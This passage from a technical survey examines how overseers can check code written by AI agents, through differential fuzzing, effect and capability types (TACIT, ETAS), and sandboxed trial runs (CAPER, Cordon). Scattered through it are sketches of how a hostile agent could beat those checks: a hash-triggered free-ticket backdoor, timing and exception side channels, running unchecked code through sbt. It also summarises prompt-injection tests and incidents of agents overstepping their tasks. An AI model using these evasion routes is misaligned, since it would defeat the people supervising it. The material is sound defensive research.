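A more serious limitation is that *q* describes only the inputs the generator produces. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) gives an example. A system called Syzygy used a language model to translate a file-compression program from C to Rust. Its developers reported that the translation passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. But given an empty file, the original writes a short closing block and the translation writes nothing. The 3/*n* rule puts *q* below three in a million for inputs like those the developers sampled, which may well be correct, but this bound doesn't apply to the empty file because it was outside the sampled range.

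Hassnain re-tested published translations from eleven such systems and found faulty translations from every system. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. For 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault. Some checks compared nothing. In one system, a setup mistake kept the verifier from reaching the line that should have compared the results, so it passed the translation whatever the code did.

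An overseer can look for such gaps by planting bugs in working code and counting how many the check catches. Only one of the 34 systems in Hassnain's survey had been tested this way. Hassnain's own tests caught between 20% and 91% of planted bugs, depending on the system. In the worst case, most of the missed bugs were in code that the test inputs never ran. A clean result from a check that catches only a fifth of planted bugs is weak evidence that the code is free of bugs.

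A few well-chosen inputs can catch more errors than thousands of random ones. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that had to keep giving the same results after an upgrade to the software they run on. When they checked the repaired programs against the requirements using only typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note for the upgrade, cut this to 6.5%.

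Those repairs came from a menu that the researchers had written. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input still cut the share of wrong programs that got through from 52% to 11% for one smaller model, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, so its result is uncertain, but a better programmer's remaining mistakes are likely to be the ones that obvious tests miss.

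This all assumes that the agent is trying to get the code right. An agent that wants to change the program's behaviour can choose which inputs trigger the change. Suppose the pricing function also receives a 32-bit booking number, and the agent adds a line that makes the ticket free for one particular number. The chance that 2,000 random booking numbers include that one is about 1 in 2 million. The fuzzer would almost certainly find nothing, and the overseer would correctly conclude that *q* is below 0.15%. But anyone who knows the number could travel free every day. The harm depends on who can supply the input, which *q* doesn't measure.

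Keeping the test inputs secret would not help, because the agent only needs a number that a random sample is unlikely to contain. Some fuzzers could find the number by tracking how close an input comes to satisfying a comparison, or by copying constants out of the program and trying them as inputs, two techniques mentioned in *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020). An agent could defeat both by comparing a cryptographic hash of a longer input, such as the passenger's name and address, with a stored value. The fuzzer then could not tell when an input was close, and trying the stored value as an input would not satisfy the comparison.

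The overseer could also reject any change that contains a new line the fuzzer never ran. This would catch the free-ticket line if it sits in its own branch, but a determined agent could hide the same effect in arithmetic that runs every time. Differential fuzzing is good at finding accidental changes in behaviour, but it gives far less assurance than a proof against a strong agent that may be working against the overseer.

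### When old tests no longer fit the new code

A fuzzer or test suite has to call both versions, but refactoring often changes how to call them. If an agent renames `fare_for` to `price_for`, or moves it to another file, tests that use the old name or location will fail even though the fares are the same. Letting the agent update the tests fixes the error, but then the agent controls part of the check.

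Ayub and colleagues designed SemaDiff to avoid this problem in Java programs. It first looks for unchanged code that calls the changed code. Then a language model writes an additional class that uses the changed code through public methods and compiles with both the old and new versions. Finally, the model writes tests for these callers, and SemaDiff runs them on both versions. If any result differs, it reports that the commit changed behaviour.

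In one commit, for example, a developer renamed a private method from `defensiveCopy` to `clone`. The generated class uses neither name because it calls the public method `getConfigurations`, which calls the renamed method in both versions. The generated classes exposed about 98% of the changes that SemaDiff detected, whereas tests of the projects' own calling code exposed about 15%. Libraries often contain methods that nothing else in the project calls, and some calls happen only after the program has connected to a real mail server.

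Three of the researchers labelled 183 commits by hand and decided that 95 changed behaviour and 88 did not. SemaDiff classified 76% correctly. It flagged none of the 88 commits that left behaviour unchanged, but it found only 53 of the 95 that changed it.

An overseer would care most about the commits SemaDiff accepts. It failed to run on seven commits, and the published rates imply that it accepted 123 as unchanged, of which 37 (30%) had changed behaviour. On this sample the check was complete but far from sound, and soundness matters more for supervising agents.

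Some of these misses are hard to avoid. The researchers counted any added functionality as a change, including making a private method public, but a test that has to compile with both versions can't call a method that is public in only one. The model's instructions may also contribute to the misses. They ask for only passing tests when a commit is a pure refactoring, so the model may not seriously test a commit that it mistakes for one.

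When Ayub and colleagues asked ChatGPT to read each diff and judge whether it changed behaviour, it caught 87 of the 95 commits that did. About 10% of the commits it passed had changed behaviour, compared with 30% for SemaDiff, but it also wrongly flagged 16 commits that hadn't changed behaviour. A strong agent might also be able to write a diff that misleads the model. SemaDiff's rejections come with a test that anyone can rerun, so it makes sense to use both and send a commit to a person if either one flags it.

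Tests can also find more behavioural differences if they target the lines that changed. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) traces calls backwards from a changed private function to the public functions that lead to it, and tells a language model how to use those public functions. The model then writes tests, and the tool reports which changed lines the tests still haven't reached. DiffTestGen found behavioural differences in 350 of 439 pull requests. An earlier tool found them in 277, despite generating more than four times as many tests.

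### Bug fixes, where some behaviour should change

Most of the differences that Hu and colleagues found were probably intended, since developers usually submit a pull request to change something. An overseer then has to decide which are mistakes. Hu and colleagues took 70 pull requests in which only their tool had found a difference and had a language model compare the differences with the developers' descriptions. The model flagged seven pull requests, five of which contained real bugs.

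Comparing an agent's fix with a developer's fix for the same bug can also leave it unclear whether the agent's fix is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 AI-written patches that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. Generated tests found suspicious differences from the developers' patches in 260 of them. The auditors examined 77 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Bug reports often allow more than one reasonable behaviour, and some of what the developer's patch does may be accidental.

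It is easier to judge a fix if somebody states beforehand which inputs it should affect. Amazon's coding agent Kiro uses this approach, which Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* explains. The bug condition *C* is true of exactly the inputs that trigger the bug. The postcondition *P* specifies what the program should do with those inputs. A correct fix has to satisfy two properties:

- **Fix property:** for every input *x* that satisfies *C*, the result new(*x*) satisfies *P*.
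- **Preservation property:** for every input *x* that does not satisfy *C*, obs(old(*x*)) = obs(new(*x*)).

The preservation property is the definition of equivalence used for refactoring, with "not *C*" as the precondition.

Kiro's example is a program that deletes values from a binary search tree. Each node holds a value, with smaller values to its left and larger ones to its right. To delete a node that has two children, the program replaces its value with the smallest value on its right. It should start looking for that value at the right child and keep going left. The faulty program starts one step too late, at the right child's left child. If that node exists, the search still finds the smallest value. If it doesn't, the program crashes, as it does when deleting 5 from a tree with 5 at the root, 3 on the left and 7 on the right.

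*C* is "the node has two children, and its right child has no left child". *P* is that the deletion does not crash, removes the node and leaves the remaining values in the correct order. Without *P*, an agent could suppress the error message, leave 5 in the tree and call the bug fixed.

Before changing the code, Kiro writes tests for both properties and runs them on the faulty program. The tests for the fix property should fail, which confirms that the bug occurs where *C* predicts and that the tests can fail. The tests for the preservation property should pass, because they record what the program already does. Kiro then changes one line so that the search begins at the right child. When it reruns the tests, all of them should pass.

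A testing library generates hundreds of random trees for this, so the same statistics apply. If the fix leaves the results unchanged on 300 trees that don't satisfy *C*, the 3/*n* rule puts the fraction of such trees that it affects at no more than about 1%. If the bug is rare, the trees that satisfy *C* need their own generator, because a random sample might contain hardly any.

Kiro drafts *C* and *P* and shows them to the user before it writes any code. This is a good point for human review, because two short conditions take much less time to read than a large diff. But the user has to read them carefully. If the agent proposed "the node has two children" as the bug condition, the preservation property would no longer protect the two-child deletions that already worked. The agent could then change how those deletions rearrange the tree, and code that relied on the old shape might break.

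The approach is also harder to apply to performance and concurrency bugs. The same program can give different results each time it runs on the same input, so a mismatch no longer proves that the fix changed the program's behaviour.

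## Type and effect checks on code written by agents

Equivalence proofs and differential fuzzing both compare a change with an older version, but often no older version exists. If the railway asks its agent to email last month's ticket sales to the finance office, the agent will probably write a new script, run it once and throw it away. Before the script runs, an overseer can still check what kind of result it will produce and what else it could do while running.

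### What a type checker proves

A type describes a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a station. A function's type gives the kind of value it takes and the kind it returns. For example, `fareTo` might have the type `Station -> Int`, which means it takes a station and returns a whole number.

A type checker works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts. For example, if *f* has type *A* → *B* and *a* has type *A*, then *f*(*a*) has type *B*. If `fareTo` takes a station and returns a whole number, the checker accepts `fareTo(leeds) + 50` because it adds two whole numbers, and rejects `fareTo(50)` because 50 is not a station.

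The checker never runs the program. It reasons about kinds of values, so a single pass covers every input, including rare ones that a fuzzer would miss. Researchers usually prove that a type system is sound in two parts:

- **Preservation:** if an expression has type *T*, it still has type *T* after the computer carries out one step of evaluating it.
- **Progress:** an expression that passes the check is either a finished value or can take another step.

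Together these mean that an accepted program never gets stuck trying to do something meaningless, such as adding 50 to a station.

Having the right type is a much weaker property than equivalence. A version of `fareTo` that returns 0 for every station would pass the type check. The check is also incomplete, meaning that it rejects some correct code. Where the program needs a whole number, the checker rejects `if 1 < 2 then 50 else "fifty"`, although the result is always 50.

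Checking a whole snippet before running any of it also ensures that rejected code changes nothing. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. The model's code subtracts 50 but then returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance is still 100 when the agent tries again. In a language that finds such errors only when the code runs, the subtraction would already have happened, and a second attempt could take the balance to zero.

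### Adding effects to the type

The type `Station -> Int` doesn't describe a function's effects, which are anything it does besides return a value. A function of this type could email the customer list to a stranger and then return the correct fare. An effect system adds a list of possible effects to the type, as in `Station -> Int ! {network}`.

A function call's effects can come from working out which function to call (ε₁), working out its argument (ε₂) and running the function's body (ε₃). The checker assigns the call all of these effects, ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε₃, and rejects any function whose body has an effect that the function doesn't declare. An agent therefore can't hide a network request in a helper function five calls down, because the network effect must also appear in the type of every function above it in the call chain.

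*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language for agents designed around this idea. The paper cites an incident in which a sub-agent of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was assigned a read-only review but generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. A check of the project's files would have found nothing wrong, because they had not changed. In ETAS, a reviewer's declaration can limit it to two effects, querying the model and reading the project. The compiler then rejects the reviewer if its code requests any other effect.

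ETAS can also restrict the order of effects. The rule `Approval.request >> Repo.apply` requires the program to ask for approval before it applies a change to the project. The compiler works out which sequences of requests the program could make and compares them with the permitted ones. If it can't determine in advance whether the program follows the rule, it leaves a small monitor in the program to block forbidden requests at run time.

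The evaluation of these checks is small. The compiler accepted two valid test programs and rejected four that contained deliberate faults, and a coding agent written in ETAS behaved as expected in ten scripted scenarios.

The ordering rule applies only to the first change, so one request for approval is enough for any number of later changes. It also doesn't cover the answer, so a program that asks for approval, receives a "no" and makes the change anyway would satisfy the rule. Tan and colleagues' example program tests the answer separately, and the software that carries out the change has to check for consent again.

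### Capabilities and pure functions

The programming language Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking that tracks effects differently, using capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable value that code must have to use a given resource. For example, code can write to a file only if other code has passed it a value `f` that represents that file.

A function captures a capability if the function's body uses that capability, and capture checking records this in the function's type. A function that takes some text and writes it to `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces after the arrow, captures nothing. It is pure, so it can't write to a file, contact a server or print to the screen.

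Code that accepts functions with certain capabilities also accepts functions with fewer of them. The compiler therefore accepts a pure function anywhere, but it rejects a function that captures `f` where the program requires a pure one.

Capture checking also limits how long a permission lasts. A program can open a folder for one block of code and withdraw access when the block ends. An agent might try to keep access by returning a function that reads the folder later. That function's type would have to include a capability that doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the code.

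*What's in the Box* (2025) proves that a simplified core of the system is sound, using the proof checker Lean 4. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) does the same for a later version that can also group capabilities by kind.

### Earlier systems that admit untrusted code

Web browsers used to download Java programs as compiled bytecode, often from sites the user had no reason to trust. *The Java® Virtual Machine Specification, Java SE 8 Edition* (Lindholm, Yellin and colleagues, 2014) points out that the software that runs a bytecode file cannot determine whether a proper Java compiler produced it. A verifier therefore checks the file before it runs.

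According to *Low Level Security in Java*, code that Java's verifier accepts never overflows its stack, the area that holds intermediate results. The code uses only valid registers and never performs an illegal conversion, such as treating a number as a reference to an object. The verifier doesn't depend on the compiler. It also rejects some harmless programs.

Linux does something similar with eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary bug there could crash the machine, so every program has to pass a verifier before it loads (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*).

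The verifier simulates the possible paths through the program and tracks what each register holds. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, register R1 holds a valid memory address. A copy of R1 is also a valid address, but R1 + R1 is only a number, so the program may not use it to access memory. The verifier aims to ensure that accepted programs will not crash the system or access invalid memory, according to Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)*.

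Both verifiers are designed for code whose author may be hostile, and it is sensible to treat a strong agent's code the same way. But neither checks whether the program serves its purpose, so an eBPF network filter that discards every message from the payment system could pass.

### How TACIT protects secret data

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply this approach to agents in a system called TACIT. An agent normally acts through separate tool calls, such as "read this file" or "fetch this page". With TACIT it writes a short Scala program instead:

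1. The agent submits its code.
2. The Scala compiler checks the code with capture checking turned on.
3. If the check fails, nothing runs. The agent receives the error message and can try again.
4. If the check succeeds, the code runs. It can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library, which hands out the capabilities.

The main threat is that the agent leaks secrets. The model behind it usually runs on another company's servers, so anything the agent reads goes to that company. The model may also follow hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page, an attack called prompt injection. Odersky and colleagues assume that the model could be fully cooperating with an attacker.

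When the agent reads a file from a protected folder, it receives the text inside a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. To work with the contents, it has to use the wrapper's `map` method:

`def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]`

Here *T* is the type of the secret and *U* the type of the result. `map` applies a function to the secret and puts the result in a new wrapper. The arrow has no braces after it, so `map` accepts only pure functions.

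The compiler accepts this line, which removes spaces from both ends of the secret text:

`secret.map(s => s.trim)`

It rejects this one, which tries to print the secret where the agent could read it:

`secret.map(s => println(s))`

Printing requires a capability, which we can call `io`, so the function in the second line has type `String ->{io} Unit`. But `map` needs a function of type `String -> U`, so the compiler reports a type mismatch. It can do this without recognising an attack or guessing what the agent intended.

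An agent can do useful work with a document it can't read. TACIT lets the agent pass wrapped text to a second model, which the overseer trusts and runs locally, and get back a wrapped answer. If the agent prints that answer, the user sees the real text, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. If the user then asks how long a wrapped summary is, the agent can compute the length, but the number is also wrapped, so only the user sees it.

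### Three properties and a restricted language

Odersky and colleagues identify three properties that a language needs for this to work. Capability safety means that code can't forge a capability or hide from the compiler that it needs one. The wrapper's `reveal` method returns the plain secret, but calling it requires a permission value that the agent doesn't have. If the agent could forge that value, the wrapper wouldn't protect the secret.

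Capability completeness means that every effect relevant to safety requires a capability. If the language had a print command that needed no capability, a function could print and still count as pure.

Local purity means that the type system can require a piece of code to have no effects, or only certain effects, while allowing other effects in the rest of the program. The agent can then write its report to a file in one line and process a secret in the next, but the code that processes the secret cannot write to a file.

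Ordinary Scala lacks the first two properties because it has escape hatches, features that let an author assume a fact instead of proving it. A type cast, for instance, could tell the compiler to treat a function that uses the network as pure. The language therefore has a restricted mode for untrusted code, documented in Scala's *Safe Mode*, with six rules:

- no unchecked casts or pattern matches
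- nothing from the library module of unsafe capability features
- no annotations that switch off the compiler's checks
- no reflection, which could reach parts of the program that the compiler has not checked
- capture checking always on, including for changes to stored data
- no use of global objects unless they are safe themselves

The paper says TACIT compiles all agent code in this mode. But according to the project's code repository, lampepfl's *TACIT*, as of March 2026 the tool instead searched the code for forbidden patterns, and the developers planned to switch to the compiler's official safe mode. A list of forbidden patterns is a weaker defence because it blocks only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

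### Following information from one step to the next

Many agents run under an allow-list, a list of commands or websites that they may use without asking. Suppose the list lets an agent read files in the project folder and send requests to the company's model provider. The agent reads a confidential contract and then includes a paragraph of it in a request. Both steps are on the list, so the check approves each one, and the contract leaks. Odersky and colleagues point out that isolating the agent's code from the rest of the machine doesn't solve this either, because the isolated code is allowed to perform both operations.

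An allow-list fails here because it checks one action at a time, while the harm comes from data passing between two actions. In TACIT, the contract starts out wrapped, and every operation the agent can apply to a wrapped value returns another wrapped value. This is true of `map`, methods that combine two secrets and calls to the trusted model. Anything the agent computes from the contract's text therefore stays wrapped, however many steps it takes. The compiler needs no history of earlier actions because each variable's type shows whether its value is wrapped. This works across a whole conversation, since TACIT can keep variables from one request to the next and check new code against their types.

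An earlier system, CaMeL, attaches labels to data while the program runs. Odersky and colleagues argue that these labels disappear once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT avoids this problem by keeping a secret's plain text out of the conversation.

### Tests of TACIT's protection

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a folder of passwords, access keys and confidential documents. They gave agents 12 legitimate tasks, such as listing a program's features or summarising a confidential incident report. They paired each task with ten prompt injections, including notes in code comments, fake error messages and ready-made code for reading the secrets. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as somebody entitled to them. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped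 and once with them as ordinary text.

| Model | Secrets | No leak under injection | No leak after malicious request | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | wrapped | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | wrapped | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 88.3% |

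No secrets leaked while they were wrapped. But the injections were too weak to show much, since Claude resisted all 120 even without the types. Most of the difference in leaks with and without the wrapper comes from MiniMax's response to 11 malicious requests. The argument from the wrapper's type is a better reason to trust it than the trials, which mainly show that the implementation has no obvious hole.

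The wrapper did not make the agents less useful, and Claude completed more tasks with it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that this increase may be an artefact of their set-up, because without the wrapper Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office work, team chat and travel. None of 963 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one succeeded against o4-mini. In that case, the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

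TACIT's protection on AgentDojo may have reduced its task success. The paper describes its task success as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini TACIT did worse in all four areas, including office work, where it scored 53% against CaMeL's 81%. With Gemini, each system did better in two of the four areas.

The AgentDojo version also seems to relax the purity rule. According to the agent's instructions, side effects inside a function passed to `map` happen immediately, so the agent should put them exactly where it wants them. Some tasks probably need this, such as paying a bill whose details are in a protected file. If the rule is relaxed, these results are weaker evidence about the strict wrapper than those from the purpose-built test.

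### Whether agents can work under the restrictions

A safe check is not worth having if it rejects most of an agent's useful code. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT on both the airline and retail tasks. On 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. In the customer-service tests, at most 8% of the code snippets needed another attempt. Checking a snippet took less than a second.

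LACUNA, a later system from the same group, had less encouraging results. It checks the agent's code in a similar way, but the agent also writes the program that controls its own next steps. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but a company would notice a 14-point drop. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29% with LACUNA and 33% with ordinary tool calls. On the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of Gemini's code, so the model made no progress on most of its turns.

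The two systems differ in several ways, so the types may not have caused the drop. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models write worse Scala than Python because they have seen less of it in training. A model that writes poor Scala gets less done, but its rejected code does no harm.

### What the compiler takes on trust

TACIT's trusted base includes the compiler, the software that runs the code, TACIT's own library and the local model. The library has to use operations that are forbidden to the agent, such as opening real files. Its programmers mark such code "assume safe", and the compiler then lets agents call the code but doesn't apply the restrictions to it. In Scala, the programmer has to verify that this code is safe, informally or with a formal proof.

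One example in the documentation is an email function that shows the user each message and sends it only after the user agrees. This is safe only if users read what they approve, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The system as a whole also has no proof yet. Existing proofs cover the core of capture checking, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own argument.

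Types don't track exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program. An agent could pass `map` a pure function that divides by zero if the secret begins with "A". If the agent could see whether the program failed, it would learn whether the first letter was "A", and with repeated tests it could recover the whole secret. Odersky and colleagues say it would be impractical to track every possible division by zero or memory shortage in the types. Instead, TACIT catches exceptions at run time and can wrap the failure like any other secret. In the AgentDojo version, a function that fails inside the wrapper looks to the agent like one that succeeded. This closes the leak, but the agent can't tell when its own code is broken.

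Timing is harder to hide, and it can reveal a secret key much as it revealed the access code. An agent could write a function that runs for a long time if a chosen bit of the key is 1 and finishes at once if it is 0. If the agent can time its code, it would learn one bit per run. Odersky and colleagues treat such channels as outside the scope of their system.

The protection also stops when the agent's code starts another program. The compiler can't check that program, so the overseer must again rely on an allow-list of commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and also isolating the agent's code. But one of their examples of a safe command is `sbt`, a tool for building Scala projects that runs whatever code is in the project's build file. An agent that can edit that file can therefore use `sbt` to run unchecked code.

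All of this assumes the agent has no other way to act. Coding agents usually come with their own tools for running commands and editing files, and lampepfl advises users to turn these off. If an overseer leaves them on, the agent can read the secret file directly.

Someone also has to write the interface through which the agent acts. Odersky and colleagues put the shared part at about 1,000 lines of Scala, written once. Each new area of work also needs a list of its data types and operations, which took a few hundred lines each for the airline and the retailer. The researchers argue that such a list is no longer than the tool descriptions it replaces, and that an agent could draft it for a person to review. That review deserves some care because the interface determines what the agent can do.

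### Harm within the permissions granted

The airline interface includes the function `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`. If an agent cancels the wrong customer's flight, the code still compiles, because the agent passed the function a string, as its type requires, and used a permission it was meant to have. Odersky and colleagues say they aim to prevent only unauthorised access and leaks, not wrong answers or mistakes in reasoning.

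An attacker can exploit this too. When Zhao and colleagues ran LACUNA on AgentDojo, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one against o4-mini. They note that the compiler can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs. It also can't check whether the overseer granted more capabilities than the task required. A person has to decide, for example, that an agent that only reports on ticket sales should not be able to issue refunds.

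Zhao and colleagues propose more detailed types as a partial remedy. For example, a type could require a number to lie within a certain range, or relate a function's output to its input. The railway could then make the compiler reject any refund larger than the ticket price. The compiler would still accept a full refund to a passenger who had already made the journey, unless someone had thought to write a rule against that too.

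## Trial runs in a sandbox before an action takes effect

A type checker can't see inside a program that the agent's code starts, and coding agents start other programs all the time. An overseer can instead do a trial run of the action in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, to see its effects before they can do damage. The overseer can then commit the effects, which makes them permanent, or roll them back, which discards them.

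### One command with two results

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a command's result matters. A user asks an agent to remove old build output and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` looks up "clean" in the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In one project, those instructions delete only the `build/` folder, which the next build recreates, but in another they delete the source code in `src/` and the project's history in `.git/`. Because the command is identical in both projects, a check that reads only the command can't approve it in one and reject it in the other.

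A trial run can tell the two apart:

1. Save a snapshot *s* of the current state.
2. Run the action in the sandbox, and hold back its output from the agent.
3. Record its effects *E*, such as the files it created, changed or deleted.
4. Test whether *E* satisfies a rule *R*.
5. If it does, commit: keep the new state and give the agent the output. If it does not, or if the record is incomplete, roll back: restore *s* and give the agent the reason.

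For this command, *R* could be that every deleted path lies inside `build/`:

for every *p* in deleted(*E*), location(*p*) is inside `build/`.

A short program can test this without understanding the Makefile. The function `location` follows links to find where a file really is. If `build/icons` is a link to `src/icons`, deleting `build/icons/train.png` deletes a source file, although the path begins with `build/`.

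The rule covers only deletion, so it would accept a command that empties every source file without deleting any. A stricter rule would require every file outside `build/` to have the same contents before and after the command runs. This catches the emptied files, but it also rejects a harmless build that puts the finished program in another folder.

### How CAPER records and judges effects

Wu and colleagues' system CAPER, released in October 2026, follows this procedure for every shell command an agent proposes. It runs the command without network access in a container, a sandbox with its own files and processes. It also logs the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server.

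The raw log for a typical command is about 62 kilobytes, most of it routine. CAPER reduces this to an effects report of about 1 kilobyte:

- It removes the accesses that the shell and the logging tool make on their own.
- It keeps lasting changes to files, attempted connections and printed output. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed.
- For each connection or piece of output, it lists the files that the same process had read beforehand.
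- It keeps any reading of passwords or keys, even if nothing else follows.
- It notes how much it left out.

In one test, an agent ran `check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and was supposed to check its dependencies. The effects report showed that the script had read a credentials file and then tried to contact three outside addresses. Nothing in the request or the command suggested that it would do this. CAPER blocked the command.

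CAPER records all of this mechanically, but a language model, GPT-5.6-luna, decides whether to allow the command. The model receives the effects report, the user's request, the conversation so far and the command, and it answers "allow" or "block" with a reason. Because a model makes this decision instead of a fixed rule *R*, CAPER is not a sound check, even if its record of the effects is perfect.

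CAPER still did much better than the alternatives. Wu and colleagues first tested it on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which an agent can easily do harm while carrying out a reasonable request. With CAPER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems and 19.7% with no approval step.

They also built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a harmless twin with the same request and command. CAPER let 7.8% of the dangerous tasks end in harm, while the six other systems each let through at least 35.3%. CAPER wrongly blocked one of the 102 twins.

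The researchers corrected SABER's automatic grader before using it, and this correction could have favoured their own system. But with the original grader, CAPER's harm rate was 9.0% and the best rival's was 16.0%, so the correction doesn't explain the gap. The fairest comparison is probably the one inside Claude Code, where they replaced only the built-in reviewer and ran both reviewers on the same model. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks ended in harm with CAPER and 14.8% with the built-in reviewer. On the hidden-harm tasks, the rates were 6.9% and 62.7%.

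CAPER also lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. On the hidden-harm tasks, the share rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, because the agent often found a safe method after seeing the reason for a block. For example, when a compiled deployment tool overwrote a source file, CAPER rolled back the change and the agent copied the files itself. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and one and a half seconds to a blocked one, on top of roughly three seconds for the model's decision.

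### Observed and predicted effects

Instead of a trial run, a model could try to predict a command's effects by reading the files the command uses. Wu and colleagues tested this on the hidden-harm tasks. The predicting model could follow references between files up to three levels deep. The approving model received the prediction in place of the effects report.

| Information given with the conversation and command | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
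|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observations. The difference is only four tasks against eight, so it may be chance. But the approver with predictions also blocked three fifths of the harmless twins, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program that the model couldn't read. Users would soon turn off a reviewer that blocks so many harmless commands.

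Observation helped a weaker approving model much less. Its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. An accurate record is of limited use to a weak overseer that can't identify the harmful effects in it. A fixed rule avoids this problem, provided somebody can write one.

The strong model did best when it saw only the command and the effects report. One of the 102 dangerous tasks then ended in harm, and the model blocked no twins. The conversation may have made the damage seem justified, much as Anthropic's reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's own prose. But in these tasks the harm always falls on a file unrelated to the request, so the approver loses little by ignoring the request, though that would not be true in general.

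### What a rule can decide and what depends on intent

A simple program could have judged the hidden-harm tasks without a language model. The researchers' grader is itself a program that checks whether a particular file still exists with its original content. If the overseer had listed the protected files in advance, the same check could have blocked every harmful command. However, it is difficult to write such a list for each project and keep it correct for each task.

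In another test, a user asked an agent to update a database with `make migrate`, and the command also deleted three tables. The effects report recorded that the database file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and CAPER's model inferred that data had been lost. A rule could go further and reject any run that leaves fewer tables than before. But some updates are supposed to remove old tables, and neither the report nor the rule shows whether this user wanted that.

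Rules should probably decide the clear cases. A program can approve a command that changed nothing outside `build/` and reject one that altered the project's history. A person or a model then has to judge only the remaining commands, and can see a list of each command's effects as well as the command itself.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) leave that judgement to the agent and the user. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly unrecoverable. Their system, YoloFS, holds back every file change until the user commits it. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can undo its own mistakes.

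In a test on 11 routine-looking tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. The changes were still waiting for the user's approval, so a careful user could have rejected them. But at the end of a long session, a user may approve a list of file changes as readily as they approve commands.

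In CAPER's evaluation, 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm under YoloFS, a rival system. That figure counts damage the agent left in the held-back files before any user reviewed them. It fairly measures how well the agent polices itself, but it overstates the damage that would reach the user's real files.

### Several steps in one transaction

Some harm comes from a combination of permitted steps, as with the leaked contract. Similarly, an agent investigating an outage might summarise server logs that happen to contain an access key and post the summary to the team's chat.

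*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) treats the whole task as one transaction, a group of steps that the system commits or discards together. It keeps file changes in a shadow copy that only the agent's later steps can read, and it holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which results each step used, so in this case it has the chain from log to summary to message. At the end of the task, it checks the whole record against its rules. One rule forbids any chain from a secret to an unauthorised recipient, and another limits how many files a task may delete.

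The deletion limit is easy to check mechanically. The rule about secrets is only as reliable as the recorded chain, which is harder to get right because a model can reword what it read several steps earlier.

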